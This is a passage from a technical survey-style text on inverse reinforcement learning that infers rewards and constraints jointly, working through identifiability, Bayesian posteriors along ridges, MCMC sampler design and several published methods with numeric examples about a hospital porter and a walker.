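If $k=1$ and the hospital caps ward trips at 20%, the porter takes the corridor on about 70.5% of trips and the courtyard on 9.5%. Neither route has a cap, and the logarithm of the ratio of their shares is 2. The corridor saves three minutes, so the porter's penalty for its one close pass must be 1.

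The analyst can run the test without knowing the limit $b$, but must know the costs $\Psi$, which are part of what the analyst wants to infer in the joint problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the test requires known transition probabilities and constraints.

An analyst with a list of suspected rules can include all their costs in $\Psi$. If the test still succeeds, the reward is identified whichever of those rules apply, because the difference between any two rewards that fit would have to be a combination of the columns of $\Xi$. But each added rule makes success less likely. If the corridor might also have a quota, a constant, the ward cost and the corridor cost can together reproduce any pattern across the three routes, so the test fails for every feature. The porter's shares then fit any dislike of close passes from 0 to 1, because a corridor quota could account for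 some of the trips through the courtyard.

### Near misses and the amount of data needed

A rank test is pass or fail, and a pass can be misleading when data are limited. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show this for a similar rank condition for demonstrators who share a reward but act in two different environments. In their example, the demonstrators' actions have no influence on the next state, except for one action in one state of the second environment. The condition holds however weak that influence is, but when it is tiny, both demonstrators look almost optimal under the opposite of the true reward. In a third environment, where actions matter more, the best policy for this reversed reward earns about 4.81 less total true reward than the best achievable, where a single step earns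 at most 1.

They propose using principal angles, which measure how close a direction in one space is to lying within another. For the porter's three routes, the angle between the close-pass feature and the space spanned by a constant and the ward cost is about 18 degrees. If a trip through the corridor averaged only 0.1 close passes, the angle would be 2 degrees. The test would still succeed, but the analyst would have to estimate the dislike of close passes from a very small difference between the corridor and the courtyard.

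*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures curvature, which is how strongly the demonstrator's best policy responds to a small change in the reward. The analyst needs fewer demonstrations to estimate the reward in directions with larger curvature, and no number of demonstrations is enough in a direction with zero curvature.

When every action has one certain outcome and $\beta=1$, the curvature is the variance of the features across the demonstrator's trajectories. A walker with $w=2$ crosses an open field half the time, so the variance of the mud feature is 0.25. Estimating the walker's dislike of mud with a standard error of 1 then takes about 4 mornings. For a walker with $w=6$, the variance is 0.018, and the same precision takes about 57 mornings. If the field is closed, the variance is zero.

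The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires no model of the noise, only an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum. The paper proves that a new demonstrator narrows the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations if this bound is below the share of time the new demonstrator spends on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. If earlier demonstrations cover 50 pairs and the new demonstrator spends 10% of the time on other pairs, the bound must be below 0.002, with rewards scaled to add up to one. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it assumes that the demonstrators face no unknown constraints.

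### What the prior contributes along a ridge

If the analyst continues despite a failed test, Bayes' rule still gives an answer. Let $a$ be the porter's own penalty for using the ward and $b$ the penalty equivalent to a constraint on it. They have independent normal priors, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the porter can choose only between the ward and the courtyard, the demonstrations measure only the total, $a+b$. Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1.

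The sum $a+b$ and the difference $a-b$ are independent, each with a prior variance of 2. The data reduce the variance of the sum to $1/(1/2 + 1/0.01)$, or about 0.00995, and leave the variance of the difference at 2. Since $a$ is half the sum plus half the difference, and $b$ is half the sum minus half the difference,

$$\operatorname{Var}(a) = \operatorname{Var}(b) = \frac{0.00995 + 2}{4} \approx 0.502, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(a,b) = \frac{0.00995 - 2}{4} \approx -0.498.$$

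Each penalty therefore still has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the correlation between the two is −0.99. The next table shows the effect of more precise data.

| Measurement SD | Posterior SD of $a+b$ | Posterior SD of $a$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 | −0.9999 |

Reducing the measurement error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 100 times as many demonstrations but barely reduces the uncertainty in $a$ or $b$. Their standard deviations cannot fall below $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.707. An analyst who reports only the two marginals, as if they were independent, gives the total a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.1.

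The prior also determines how the total divides between the two penalties. If the measured total is 3, the posterior means of $a$ and $b$ are both about 1.5, because their priors are identical. If the prior standard deviation of $b$ is 2 instead of 1, the means become 0.6 and 2.4, so the constraint appears to account for most of the total even though the demonstrations are the same. Measuring $a$ by itself helps far more than extra demonstrations. A measurement with a standard deviation of 0.1 would reduce the standard deviation of $b$ to about 0.14.

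*Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) shows that a Bayesian analysis is always possible with a proper prior, meaning one whose total probability is 1, even if the model is not identified. But the data then leave the distribution of some quantities unchanged. Here that quantity is the difference $a-b$, whose standard deviation is 1.41 before and after the demonstrations. With flat priors extending to infinity, the posterior along the ridge would not be a probability distribution.

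The word "identified" can cause confusion here. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) calls a Bayesian model identified, in the broadest sense, if its posterior is proper. By that standard, the example with $a$ and $b$ is identified, although no amount of this data will separate the two.

*Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) describes the limit of the posterior as the amount of data grows. The posterior of the identified part concentrates on its true value, while the rest keeps its prior distribution, conditional on that value. For the porter, the posterior on $a$ and $b$ approaches their prior conditional on $a + b$ being equal to the true total.

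Data can still narrow the range of a quantity without identifying its exact value. If neither penalty can be negative and they total 0.2, each must lie between 0 and 0.2. According to *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models*, as data accumulate, the posterior shrinks to zero exponentially fast outside such bounds but stays positive inside them.

Gustafson also examines whether the distribution between the bounds is worth reporting. In one of his examples, some patients in a medical trial ignore their assigned treatment, so even unlimited data only confine the average effect to an interval. Properly updating the prior on this interval typically gave the true effect about 15% more probability density than cutting the prior off at the interval's ends. However, Gustafson drew the true effects from the same prior he used in the analysis. The result therefore supports reporting the distribution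 along a ridge if the analyst has good grounds for the prior, but gives little reason to trust a prior chosen for convenience.

A credible interval, which contains a stated share of the posterior probability, can hide this dependence. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that in large samples, highest-posterior-density sets leave out part of the estimated range that the data allow, while frequentist confidence sets extend beyond it. In the capped example with a known, active cap, the data allow any reward gap above 1.10. With a uniform prior on the share that the demonstrator would choose freely, the 95% credible interval stops at about 4.4, and it excludes larger gaps only because of the prior.

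### Hard constraints and the noise rule

A single clean violation rules out a hard constraint, but one trip through the ward is no evidence against a limit of one trip in five. If the porter uses the ward on 30% of trips, it takes about 64 trips for that share to be two standard errors above the 20% limit.

Confirming a hard constraint is more difficult, and it depends on the assumed noise rule. Infinitely many detours would identify a closed field under the exponential rule. But other choices of the term $\mathcal{E}(\mu)$ give rules that can reduce the probability of an inferior action to exactly zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour return to the actions with rewards of 0 and 2, this time without a cap, and replace the negative entropy with half the sum of the squared shares. The demonstrator then always takes the better action, and would do so however low the other action's reward was.

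Under this rule, a walker with $w=0$ always crosses an open field, one with $w=2$ crosses half the time, and one with $w$ of 3 or more never crosses. After an unlimited number of detours, four of the six pairs remain: an open field with $w=6$, and a closed field with any of the three dislikes. All four had the same prior probability and explain the detours equally well, so the probability of a closed field never goes above 0.75. With the exponential rule, it would approach 1. We cannot tell from the demonstrations alone which rule is right, because both allow for a walker who has never crossed so far.

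### Checks to run before collecting data

A model of the environment and some simulated demonstrators are enough for these checks:

1. List every unknown feature of the reward and every cost that a rule might limit. Include unlikely rules and give them low prior probabilities.
2. Run the rank test for the planned setting with all the suspected costs in $\Psi$, and calculate the smallest principal angle. If the test fails or the angle is close to zero, look for an option that changes the feature without changing any of the suspected costs.
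3. Use the curvature to estimate how many demonstrations the required precision would take, first for a mild dislike and then for the strongest plausible one.
4. Simulate a record far larger than the budget allows, and calculate the posterior with two defensible priors. Wherever the answers still differ, the prior is determining the result.
5. Repeat the calculation with a noise rule that lets probabilities reach zero.
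6. For the explanations that remain, work out what each would recommend in the intended use. If the recommendations differ, spend part of the budget on another kind of evidence.

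## Sampling the joint posterior

The walker's six pairs of taste and rule fit in a small table, but each additional tile that might be forbidden doubles the number of pairs. A map with 100 such tiles has about $10^{30}$ possible constraint sets, not counting the possible reward weights. Oldenburg and Tan kept a separate belief for each of their 68 norms because they considered the exact posterior over about $3 \times 10^{20}$ sets intractable.

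Sampling can preserve the correlations between rewards and constraints that are lost when beliefs about each are kept separate. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves between pairs $(w, C)$ in random steps, designed so that the share of time it spends at each pair approaches that pair's posterior probability. As *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out for rewards alone, the method needs only the ratio of two hypotheses' posterior probabilities, so the sum over all hypotheses, which is infeasible to compute, cancels out.

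### One round of the sampler

The chain starts from any pair whose constraints the demonstrations all obey. Each round then has six steps:

1. Add a small random amount to the weights $w$ to get a proposal $w'$.
2. Solve the planning problem for $w'$ with the constraints $C$ in force, which gives the normalizer $Z(w',C)$ and hence the likelihood.
3. Divide the new pair's likelihood times prior by the old pair's. If the ratio is 1 or more, accept $w'$. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio, and keep $w$ if it fails.
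4. Pick a tile at random and flip its indicator, from allowed to forbidden or back, to get $C'$. If a demonstration enters a newly forbidden tile, reject the flip at once.
5. Otherwise solve the planning problem again, for the current weights and $C'$, and accept or reject by the same rule.
6. Record the current pair, whether or not it has changed.

Once the chain has run long enough that its starting point no longer affects the samples, the fraction of samples in which a tile is forbidden estimates the marginal probability of that constraint. The samples also show which reward weights tend to occur with which constraints.

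In the muddy example, after five detours, a chain at "strong dislike, field open" always accepts a proposal to close the field, since this raises the posterior from 0.2315 to 0.2535. It accepts the reverse with probability 0.91. From "no dislike, field closed", it would accept a proposal to open the field only about once in 40,000 attempts. But all three levels of dislike are equally probable while the field is closed, so the chain can move freely from $w=0$ to $w=6$ and open the field from there. In the long run, the field is closed in 76% of the records, as in the table.

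### Where the computing time goes

Steps 2 and 5 take almost all of the time. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies repeated planning as the main obstacle in ordinary Bayesian reward inference, where the sampler may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times. An unknown constraint roughly doubles the number of planning problems to solve per round and adds many unknowns for the chain to explore.

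Shah and colleagues give the computation for one normalizer as the number of states times the number of actions times the trajectory length. On a 10-by-10 grid with five actions and 20-step trajectories, that is 10,000 elementary updates, and 100,000 rounds take about two billion. If each side of the grid and the trajectories become ten times as long, the total rises a thousandfold, to about two trillion.

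*Walking the Values* avoids most of this by reversing the calculation. It samples the action values $Q$ and works out the reward from them, which takes far less computation than going from reward to values. The method covers rewards only, but the same reversal should be possible with a hard constraint. For an allowed action,

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V_C(s')\bigr], \qquad V_C(s) = \log \sum_{a \text{ allowed by } C} e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

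Flipping an indicator then changes the implied rewards, and so the value of the prior, but doesn't require solving a new planning problem. The rewards of forbidden actions do not appear in these equations, so their distribution has to come from the prior.

### Why single changes stall on a ridge

Even with faster planning, sampling is slow if the chain moves only a little at each step. In the porter example, the porter's own penalty for the ward, $a$, and the penalty equivalent to a rule, $b$, affect the record only through their sum. A Gibbs sampler updates one unknown at a time by drawing it from its distribution given the current values of the others. With $b$ fixed, the data determine $a$ to within about 0.1, but the standard deviation of $a$ over the whole posterior is 0.71. Each update can therefore move only a short way along the ridge of values that have nearly the same sum.

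For two normal unknowns with correlation $\rho$, successive values of $a$ have correlation $\rho^2$ after a sweep over both, so it takes about $(1+\rho^2)/(1-\rho^2)$ sweeps to equal one independent draw. That is about 100 sweeps when the measurement error is 0.1 and about 10,000 when it is 0.01. More demonstrations make the ridge narrower but no shorter, which slows the sampler.

A combined move fixes this by adding some amount to $a$ and subtracting the same amount from $b$, which leaves the sum and the likelihood unchanged. Only the prior then limits the step size, so a chain that alternates these moves with ordinary ones can cross the whole ridge in a few rounds.

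Changing one variable at a time can fail completely when one of the variables indicates whether a rule exists. Suppose a rule against using the ward would add a fixed penalty of 5 per trip, and the porter's own dislike of the ward adds a penalty of $k$. The ward route saves five minutes, worth 1 each. In 56 trips the porter uses the ward 15 times, which implies a total penalty of about 6, with a standard error of 0.3. A rule with $k=1$ and no rule with $k=6$ explain this equally well, but moving between them requires changing both the indicator and $k$.

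If the chain removes the rule and leaves $k$ at 1, the model predicts ward trips 98% of the time, and the likelihood falls by a factor of more than $10^{57}$. If the chain raises $k$ to 6 first, the total becomes 11 and the likelihood falls by a factor of about $10^{25}$. If each step can change only the rule or $k$, the best route removes the rule when $k$ is about 3.9, but this route still passes through pairs whose likelihood is about a trillionth of the best pair's, so no chain of practical length will complete it.

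The combined move either drops the rule and adds 5 to $k$, or imposes the rule and subtracts 5, so the total stays at 6. The chain rejects any move that would make $k$ negative. Suppose the prior gives the rule even odds and gives $k$ an exponential distribution with a mean of 4. The chain then accepts the step from $k=1$ to $k=6$ with probability $e^{-5/4}$, or 0.29, and always accepts the step back. The rule is in force in about 78% of the records, a figure that comes from the prior, as it always does along a ridge.

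These acceptance rules are valid because each direction of the move exactly undoes the other. If the move draws the new penalty at random, the ratio in step 3 must also be multiplied by the density of proposing the return step divided by the density of proposing the outward one. Random draws are useful for hard constraints, which no finite penalty matches exactly. The move drops the constraint and draws a penalty large enough to make entry rare, so the likelihood falls only by the factor $(1-p_w(C))^N$. For a walker with 165 detours, opening the field while raising the dislike to 6 divides the likelihood by about 20.

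### Checking a chain

A stalled chain can look as if it has converged. In the porter example with single changes, $k$ fluctuates steadily around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the samples show no sign of another explanation near 6. The most useful check is to run several chains from very different explanations, because chains that start near each other can agree and all be wrong. One chain starts with rules accounting for as much as possible, another with taste accounting for as much as possible, and one or two start in between. Without the combined move, the estimated probability of the rule is 1 in a chain that starts with it and 0 in a chain that starts without it. With the combined move, both chains settle at 0.78.

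The joint samples also need a plot, with a reward weight on one axis and a constraint's penalty or indicator on the other. The porter's $a$ and $b$ form a thin band sloping downwards, a relationship that separate histograms would hide by showing one ordinary hump for each. If the band ends abruptly where the prior still allows other values, the chain has probably not reached them. The number of recorded samples doesn't show whether the chain has covered the whole band. If the chain produces one independent draw per 100 sweeps, 10,000 sweeps are worth about 100 independent draws.

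Both checks could miss a mistake in the code, so analysts should also test the sampler on simulated data. They draw weights and constraints from the prior, simulate demonstrations from them, run the sampler, and repeat this perhaps 200 times. The 90% intervals should then contain the true weight in about 180 runs, with a standard deviation of about four. Among tiles that the sampler gives a probability near 0.75 of being forbidden, about three quarters should be forbidden.

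When the posterior has a ridge, even a correct sampler won't recover the truth in every case. If the simulated porter has $k=6$ and no rule, a correct sampler still reports a rule with probability 0.78. The true values used in the test must be drawn from the whole prior, because if every simulated porter is under a rule, a broken sampler that always answers "rule" will get a perfect score. Even a sampler that passes can be wrong about real people, because the simulated porters act with the noise that the model assumes.

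### Subgoals and local constraints as paired unknowns

In 2019, Park and colleagues sampled goals and constraints together. Their robot had to learn a manipulation task, such as passing a clamp along a pipe, from a single demonstration. Constraints in such tasks often apply only part of the time. The clamp can approach the pipe at any angle, but it must stay aligned with the pipe once it surrounds it.

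The model divides the demonstration into segments. Each segment $j$ has an unknown subgoal $g_j$ and an unknown set of local constraints $c_j$. The reward is 1 at the subgoal and 0 elsewhere. A local constraint requires a feature, such as the distance from the pipe's centre line, to stay within a tolerance of its average value in that segment.

The number of segments is also unknown, so Park and colleagues put a Dirichlet process prior on the assignment of observations to segments. Under this prior, an observation joins an existing segment with probability proportional to the number of observations already in it, and starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant $\eta$. If 15 other observations are in one segment and 5 are in another, with $\eta = 10$ the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.17 for the existing segments and 0.33 for a new one. With $\eta = 0.001$, the probability of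 a new segment is about 0.00005.

The model enforces constraints through the transition probabilities, setting the probability of every next state that breaks a constraint to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. If an action leads to three states with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the last is forbidden, the first two become 0.67 and 0.33. This makes the action look safe, so an expert who avoids it because of the 10% risk seems to have no reason to. The truncation is therefore better suited to tasks with little randomness.

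The sampler alternates between two updates. It first draws a segment for each observation, with probability proportional to the Dirichlet process prior times how well the segment's subgoal and constraints explain the observed action. It then draws a new subgoal and constraint set together for each segment, given the observations assigned to it. This is called blocked Gibbs sampling because the pair is drawn as one block, which lets the sampler switch from one combination to another without passing through a bad mixture of the two. The printed formula for the second update adds the likelihoods of the segment's observations, but they should be multiplied if the choices are independent.

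To save time, the method precomputes action values for every combination of subgoal and constraint. The average feature values change whenever an observation moves to another segment, so the method divides each feature's range into a fixed number of levels and looks up the nearest level.

Park and colleagues trained each method on one demonstration with a straight pipe, then tested it from 100 random starting poses on each of four pipes. The table gives the number of successes. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for $\eta = 0.001$, which led to few subgoals, and the second is for $\eta = 10$, which led to many.

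| Method | Straight pipe | 90° bend | 180° bend | Multibend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed reward | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Learned maximum-entropy reward | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Subgoals only | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Subgoals and local constraints | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 97, 98 | 95, 98 |

In this model, a curved path can mean either that a constraint keeps the demonstrator off the direct line or that the demonstrator has subgoals at several points along the way. The straight pipe cannot separate these explanations, because the subgoal-only method succeeds there every time. The bent pipes show which explanation transfers, because "stay aligned with the pipe" still applies to them, while a list of points taken from a straight pipe is useless.

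The test measures completed tasks, so it does not establish whether the posterior probabilities were right. Park and colleagues do not report these probabilities for individual constraints. Their controller follows the most frequent sample, so a constraint that holds in 55% of the samples and one that holds in all of them can have the same effect on the robot.

Two shortcuts also limit what the sampler can find. It draws subgoals only from the states observed in that segment, so it can never infer that the demonstrator was prevented from reaching a subgoal. It also considers either all the constraints consistent with a segment or none, which reduces 32 possible constraint sets to two when there are five features. If the clamp stayed at a constant distance by chance while a real constraint governed its angle, the sampler must accept both constraints or neither.

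The reward in this model has no weights for things the demonstrator dislikes. The model therefore cannot represent a walker who avoids a field because he hates mud, and the sampler has to infer that the field is closed or that he has an errand at its corner. The method infers goals and constraints jointly, but its posterior has no ridge between dislike and prohibition because the model assumes the demonstrator has no dislikes.

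### What Bayesian constraint methods hold fixed

The 2022 method of Papadimitriou and colleagues keeps the reward fixed, so its chain samples only constraint sets and penalties. But as Liu and colleagues describe it, each new combination of the two still requires recalculating the action values. The method suits discrete maps, and a hierarchical version infers constraints in parts of a map and then combines them.

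Liu and colleagues also describe using the posterior from one run as the prior for the next. This is sound if each run uses new demonstrations. If ten runs all used the walker's same five detours, those detours would count as fifty, and the probability of a closed field would rise from 0.76 to 0.88 with no new evidence.

After sampling, the method can report either the most probable combination or the average over the samples. The choice matters when one rule can substitute for another. In the earlier case, where either a closed field or a closed lane would block the shortcut, the average gives each rule a probability of 0.53. The most probable combination includes only one of them, selected arbitrarily because the two are tied.

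Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, sample the posterior using people's comparisons between demonstrations. The likelihood depends only on the total rewards of the recorded trajectories, so the sampler never has to solve a planning problem. In two simulated running tasks it took 3,298 and 3,165 seconds, six to seven times faster than a method that alternates between planning and inference, which took 20,650 and 22,703 seconds.

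Their reward at a state is

$$r(s) = (w_n + c \circ w_p)^\top \phi(s),$$

where $w_n$ holds the known nominal weights, $w_p$ the unknown penalties, and $c$ an indicator of 0 or 1 for each feature, and the circle multiplies element by element. In each round the sampler picks a feature and either flips its indicator or adds normal noise to its penalty. It accepts any change that raises the likelihood, and accepts others with a probability equal to the likelihood ratio. It returns the most probable penalties and indicators.

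Only the product $c\,w_p$ enters this likelihood. A feature with $c=1$ and a penalty of −0.001 is practically the same as one with $c=0$, so we cannot tell from the data whether a negligible constraint exists. When $c=0$, the likelihood does not depend on $w_p$, and the sampler accepts every change to $w_p$. After 400 changes with a standard deviation of 1, the penalty will typically be about 20 away from where it started. If the sampler then proposes setting $c$ back to 1, the proposal includes a penalty of arbitrary size and will usually be rejected.

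The acceptance rule includes no prior, so the share of rounds with $c=1$ cannot be interpreted as the probability of a constraint. A proper prior on the penalty would solve this, but the resulting probability would depend on the prior's width. Suppose a feature's penalty is estimated at 0 with a standard error of 0.5, and the prior odds of a constraint are even. The probability that there is no constraint is then 0.69 if penalties have a prior standard deviation of 1, 0.95 if it is 10, and 0.995 if it is 100. A more natural solution is to define a constraint as a penalty of at least some stated size, so that the data could contradict $c=1$.

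Papadimitriou and Brown tested the method on a point moving across a plane towards a goal, with an orange and a red region to avoid. The four features were the inverse distance to the goal (true weight 1), being in the orange region (−10), being in the red region (−100), and not having reached the goal yet (−1). The sampler started from nominal weights of 1, 0, 0 and −1, so it had to infer the penalties for the two regions. It received 60 good, 60 bad and 60 very bad demonstrations.

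In results averaged over five runs, the sampler correctly identified the two constrained features and estimated weights close to the true ones. A version without indicators also assigned penalties to the distance and arrival features, whose correct penalties were 0. The sampler with indicators still needed more information to estimate the severity of the red region. Its estimate improved significantly after the expert stated that the gap between bad and very bad demonstrations was about four times the gap between good and bad.

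The test separates constraints from preferences because the nominal weights are known. The orange region has a nominal weight of 0, so the whole −10 must be a constraint. If $w_n$ were unknown too, the likelihood would depend only on the sum $w_n + c\,w_p$, and any split of the −10 between the two terms would fit equally well, as with the porter's two penalties.

### Samplers and variational methods since 2025

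No sampler or variational method from 2025 or 2026 appears to report the full joint posterior over unknown reward weights and unknown constraints. Researchers have improved reward inference and constraint inference separately. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimate distributions over rewards, with no unknown constraint. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses parallel computation to speed up Gibbs sampling when several experts have different rewards. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) samples a posterior over the constraint alone. Shah and colleagues estimate both unknowns, but they use a form of expectation-maximisation that returns one best set of weights and one set of constraints. Zhang and colleagues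 fit a single constraint network.

Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation. They find the member of a simple family of distributions that is closest to the posterior, which scales to problems where a chain would take too long. Liu and colleagues describe one for constraints that gives each state-action pair its own distribution over how permissible it is. Separate distributions fit a ridge poorly. If a variational method fits independent normal distributions to the porter's $a$ and $b$, the usual criterion gives each a standard deviation of 0.10, when the correct value is 0.71. Without a correlation, the approximation can stay within the narrow band only by covering a small piece of it.

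*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly criticises an earlier method for tying its distribution over rewards to a single estimate of the action values, which greatly reduced the variance. An analyst who samples rewards but fixes the constraint at its best estimate makes the same kind of error. With $b$ fixed, the porter's $a$ again has a standard deviation of 0.10.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) is the closest work to a joint sampler, though the two entangled quantities it infers are both parts of a reward. It uses observations of several groups to infer what each agent wants for itself and how much it cares about the others. Its sampler follows the gradient of the log posterior with added noise, which helps it explore a complicated posterior efficiently. The same technique could update reward weights and soft penalties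 together. Hard constraints are represented by indicators, which have no gradient, so a sampler would still need to flip them on and off, and to change rewards and constraints in the same move to get from one explanation to the other.

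## Fitting one reward and one constraint instead of a distribution

Most methods that infer both a reward and a constraint return one of each. This usually takes less computation than sampling, and a robot can plan with the result directly. But when many pairs fit the demonstrations equally well, something other than the data has to select one. If the reward is known, the usual choice, according to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is the smallest set of constraints that best explains the demonstrations. If the reward is also unknown, the selection rule can be harder to spot, because it may be implicit in the choice of features, the starting point, or the order of fitting.

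Suppose the porter goes through the ward on 88% of trips. The ward route saves five minutes, each worth 1 unit of reward, so a porter with no reason to avoid the ward would take it on 99% of trips. The difference implies a total penalty of 3 per ward trip, which a method must divide between the porter's dislike of the ward and a rule against using it.

### A unique constraint for each reward

In 2023, Liu and Zhu, in *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations*, split the problem into two levels. The outer level adjusts the reward parameters $w$, and the inner level finds the constraint that goes with each reward:

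$$\min_w\; -\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_{w,v^*(w)}(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad v^*(w) = \arg\min_v \max_\pi\; H(\pi) + J_w(\pi) - v^\top\bigl(\mu(\pi) - \hat\mu\bigr).$$

The outer objective is low when the fitted policy makes the demonstrated actions probable. In the inner problem, $J_w(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward and $H(\pi)$ is its entropy, which favours policies that keep some randomness. $\mu(\pi)$ holds the expected total of each cost feature, such as the number of ward trips, and $\hat\mu$ holds the totals in the demonstrations. The inner problem finds the penalty weights $v$ at which the policy's expected totals match those in the demonstrations.

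Liu and Zhu prove that these prices are unique for any given reward. The proof assumes the cost is a weighted sum of fixed features, though the reward can be a neural network. But the reward and constraint together are still not unique. If the porter's dislike is 1, the inner problem returns a rule with a price of 2, and if the dislike is 2.5, it returns a price of 0.5. The outer objective is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them. Liu and colleagues also note in their survey that infinitely many combinations of reward and constraint still fit under the two-level formulation.

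The path of the optimisation determines which pair of penalties the algorithm finds. Demonstrations reach Liu and Zhu's algorithm one after another, so it takes one step on the reward and one on the constraint penalties each time. For the porter, both steps are proportional to the same error, the gap between the predicted and observed share of ward trips. If both penalties start at zero and the step sizes are equal, the algorithm ends with 1.5 for dislike and 1.5 for the rule. If the reward's steps are twice as large, it ends with 2 and 1.

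An earlier paper, *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (Liu and Zhu, 2022), reverses the two levels by putting the constraint in the outer level and the reward and policy in the inner one. Both reward and cost are linear in their features. Liu and Zhu tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid where three simulated experts avoided obstacles and each other. Four learners, each with 10 to 40 trajectories, exchanged estimates but not data.

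The learned policies collected average returns between 1,873 and 1,891, about 6% below the experts' 2,003, and broke a constraint in at most 2% of cases. Yet the learners missed 18% of the true constraints, and their reward weights differed from the true ones by about 75% of the true vector's length. Nearly correct behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a correct reward. The weight error alone doesn't prove that the learned rewards rank routes incorrectly, because the true weights scaled down to a quarter of their size would also be 75% off and would still rank every route correctly.

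The 2023 experiments gave a similar result for constraints. Two patrollers swapped positions on a grid, and several versions of the algorithm learned from 40 demonstrations but were not given the reward. The versions inferred different forbidden squares, but each version's policy reached the destinations without a collision in 95.5% to 98.5% of runs. Liu and Zhu explain that the squares that differed were either behind other obstacles or in places the patrollers would rarely visit. These differences could affect performance if the patrollers had new destinations.

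### Letting the task account for as much as possible

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, state their selection rule openly. They split the total reward $r$ into a task part $r_p$, which can use only features that the analyst has chosen by hand, and a remainder $r_c$, which they read as the constraint:

$$\max_{r_p \in \mathcal{R}_p,\; r_c}\; \Bigl[\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_D[r] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - H(\pi)\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad r = r_p + r_c.$$

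The expression in the first brackets is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. It favours a total reward that is high on the demonstrations $D$ compared with what the best noisy policy $\pi$ would collect. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probability distribution $\pi$ differs from $\pi_p$, the policy of someone who cares only about the task. Subtracting it favours solutions in which the task part accounts for as much of the behaviour as its features allow.

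In the porter example, this rule can remove the constraint altogether. Suppose the only task feature is minutes, with an unknown weight. A porter who values each minute at 0.4 instead of 1 would also use the ward on 88% of trips. The task part then reproduces the record exactly and leaves no remainder that affects behaviour, even if a rule caused the whole penalty. The method can detect a constraint only when the demonstrations contain behaviour that the task features cannot reproduce.

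Jang and colleagues' main experiment meets this condition. A simulated tray had to carry an object to a goal without tilting more than 15 degrees, and the task features were the positions of the tray and the goal. Neither can express tilt, so the remainder captured all avoidance of tilting. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and the researchers tested it in 6,000 environments with three types of object. Its success rate reached 89.1%, the highest of the six methods compared. Three of the others performed similarly to one another when the start and goal resembled the demonstrations, but their success dropped sharply with new objects. Jang and colleagues attribute the drop to traces of the original task in the constraints those methods learned.

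This is good evidence that the split transfers when the hand-chosen features are right. They were right by design in this experiment, because the simulated expert's reward depended only on distance to the goal and tilt was a constraint. But an expert who merely disliked tilting would have produced the same remainder.

For a new task, the method turns the remainder into a limit, set at the highest cost of any demonstrated moment, and calculates a new multiplier instead of reusing the remainder as a fixed penalty. This is a sensible way to transfer a real constraint, but one careless moment in one demonstration loosens the limit for every later task.

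### Optimality conditions

Control engineers often start from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a trajectory must normally satisfy if no small permitted change would improve it. Let the demonstrator minimise a cost $c_w(\xi)$ with unknown weights $w$, under a constraint $g_\theta(\xi) \le 0$ with unknown parameters $\theta$. Leaving out the equations of motion, the conditions are

$$g_\theta(\xi) \le 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, g_\theta(\xi) = 0, \qquad \nabla c_w(\xi) + \lambda \nabla g_\theta(\xi) = 0.$$

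The first two conditions require the trajectory to obey the constraint and the multiplier $\lambda$ to be nonnegative. The third makes the multiplier zero wherever the constraint is inactive. The fourth links the two unknowns by requiring that, wherever the demonstrator could lower the cost by moving further, the gradient of a constraint, scaled by $\lambda$, cancels the gradient of the cost.

For example, a driver might always travel at 100 km/h. The cost is $(x-w)^2$, where $x$ is the speed and $w$ the preferred speed, and there may be a speed limit $\theta$. The fourth condition gives the multiplier $\lambda = 2(w-100)$. If the driver prefers exactly 100, the multiplier is zero and any limit is at 100 or above. If the driver would like to go faster, the limit must be exactly 100. A preferred speed of 120 then gives a multiplier of 40, and 140 gives 80. All of these combinations of preferred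 speed and limit satisfy the conditions.

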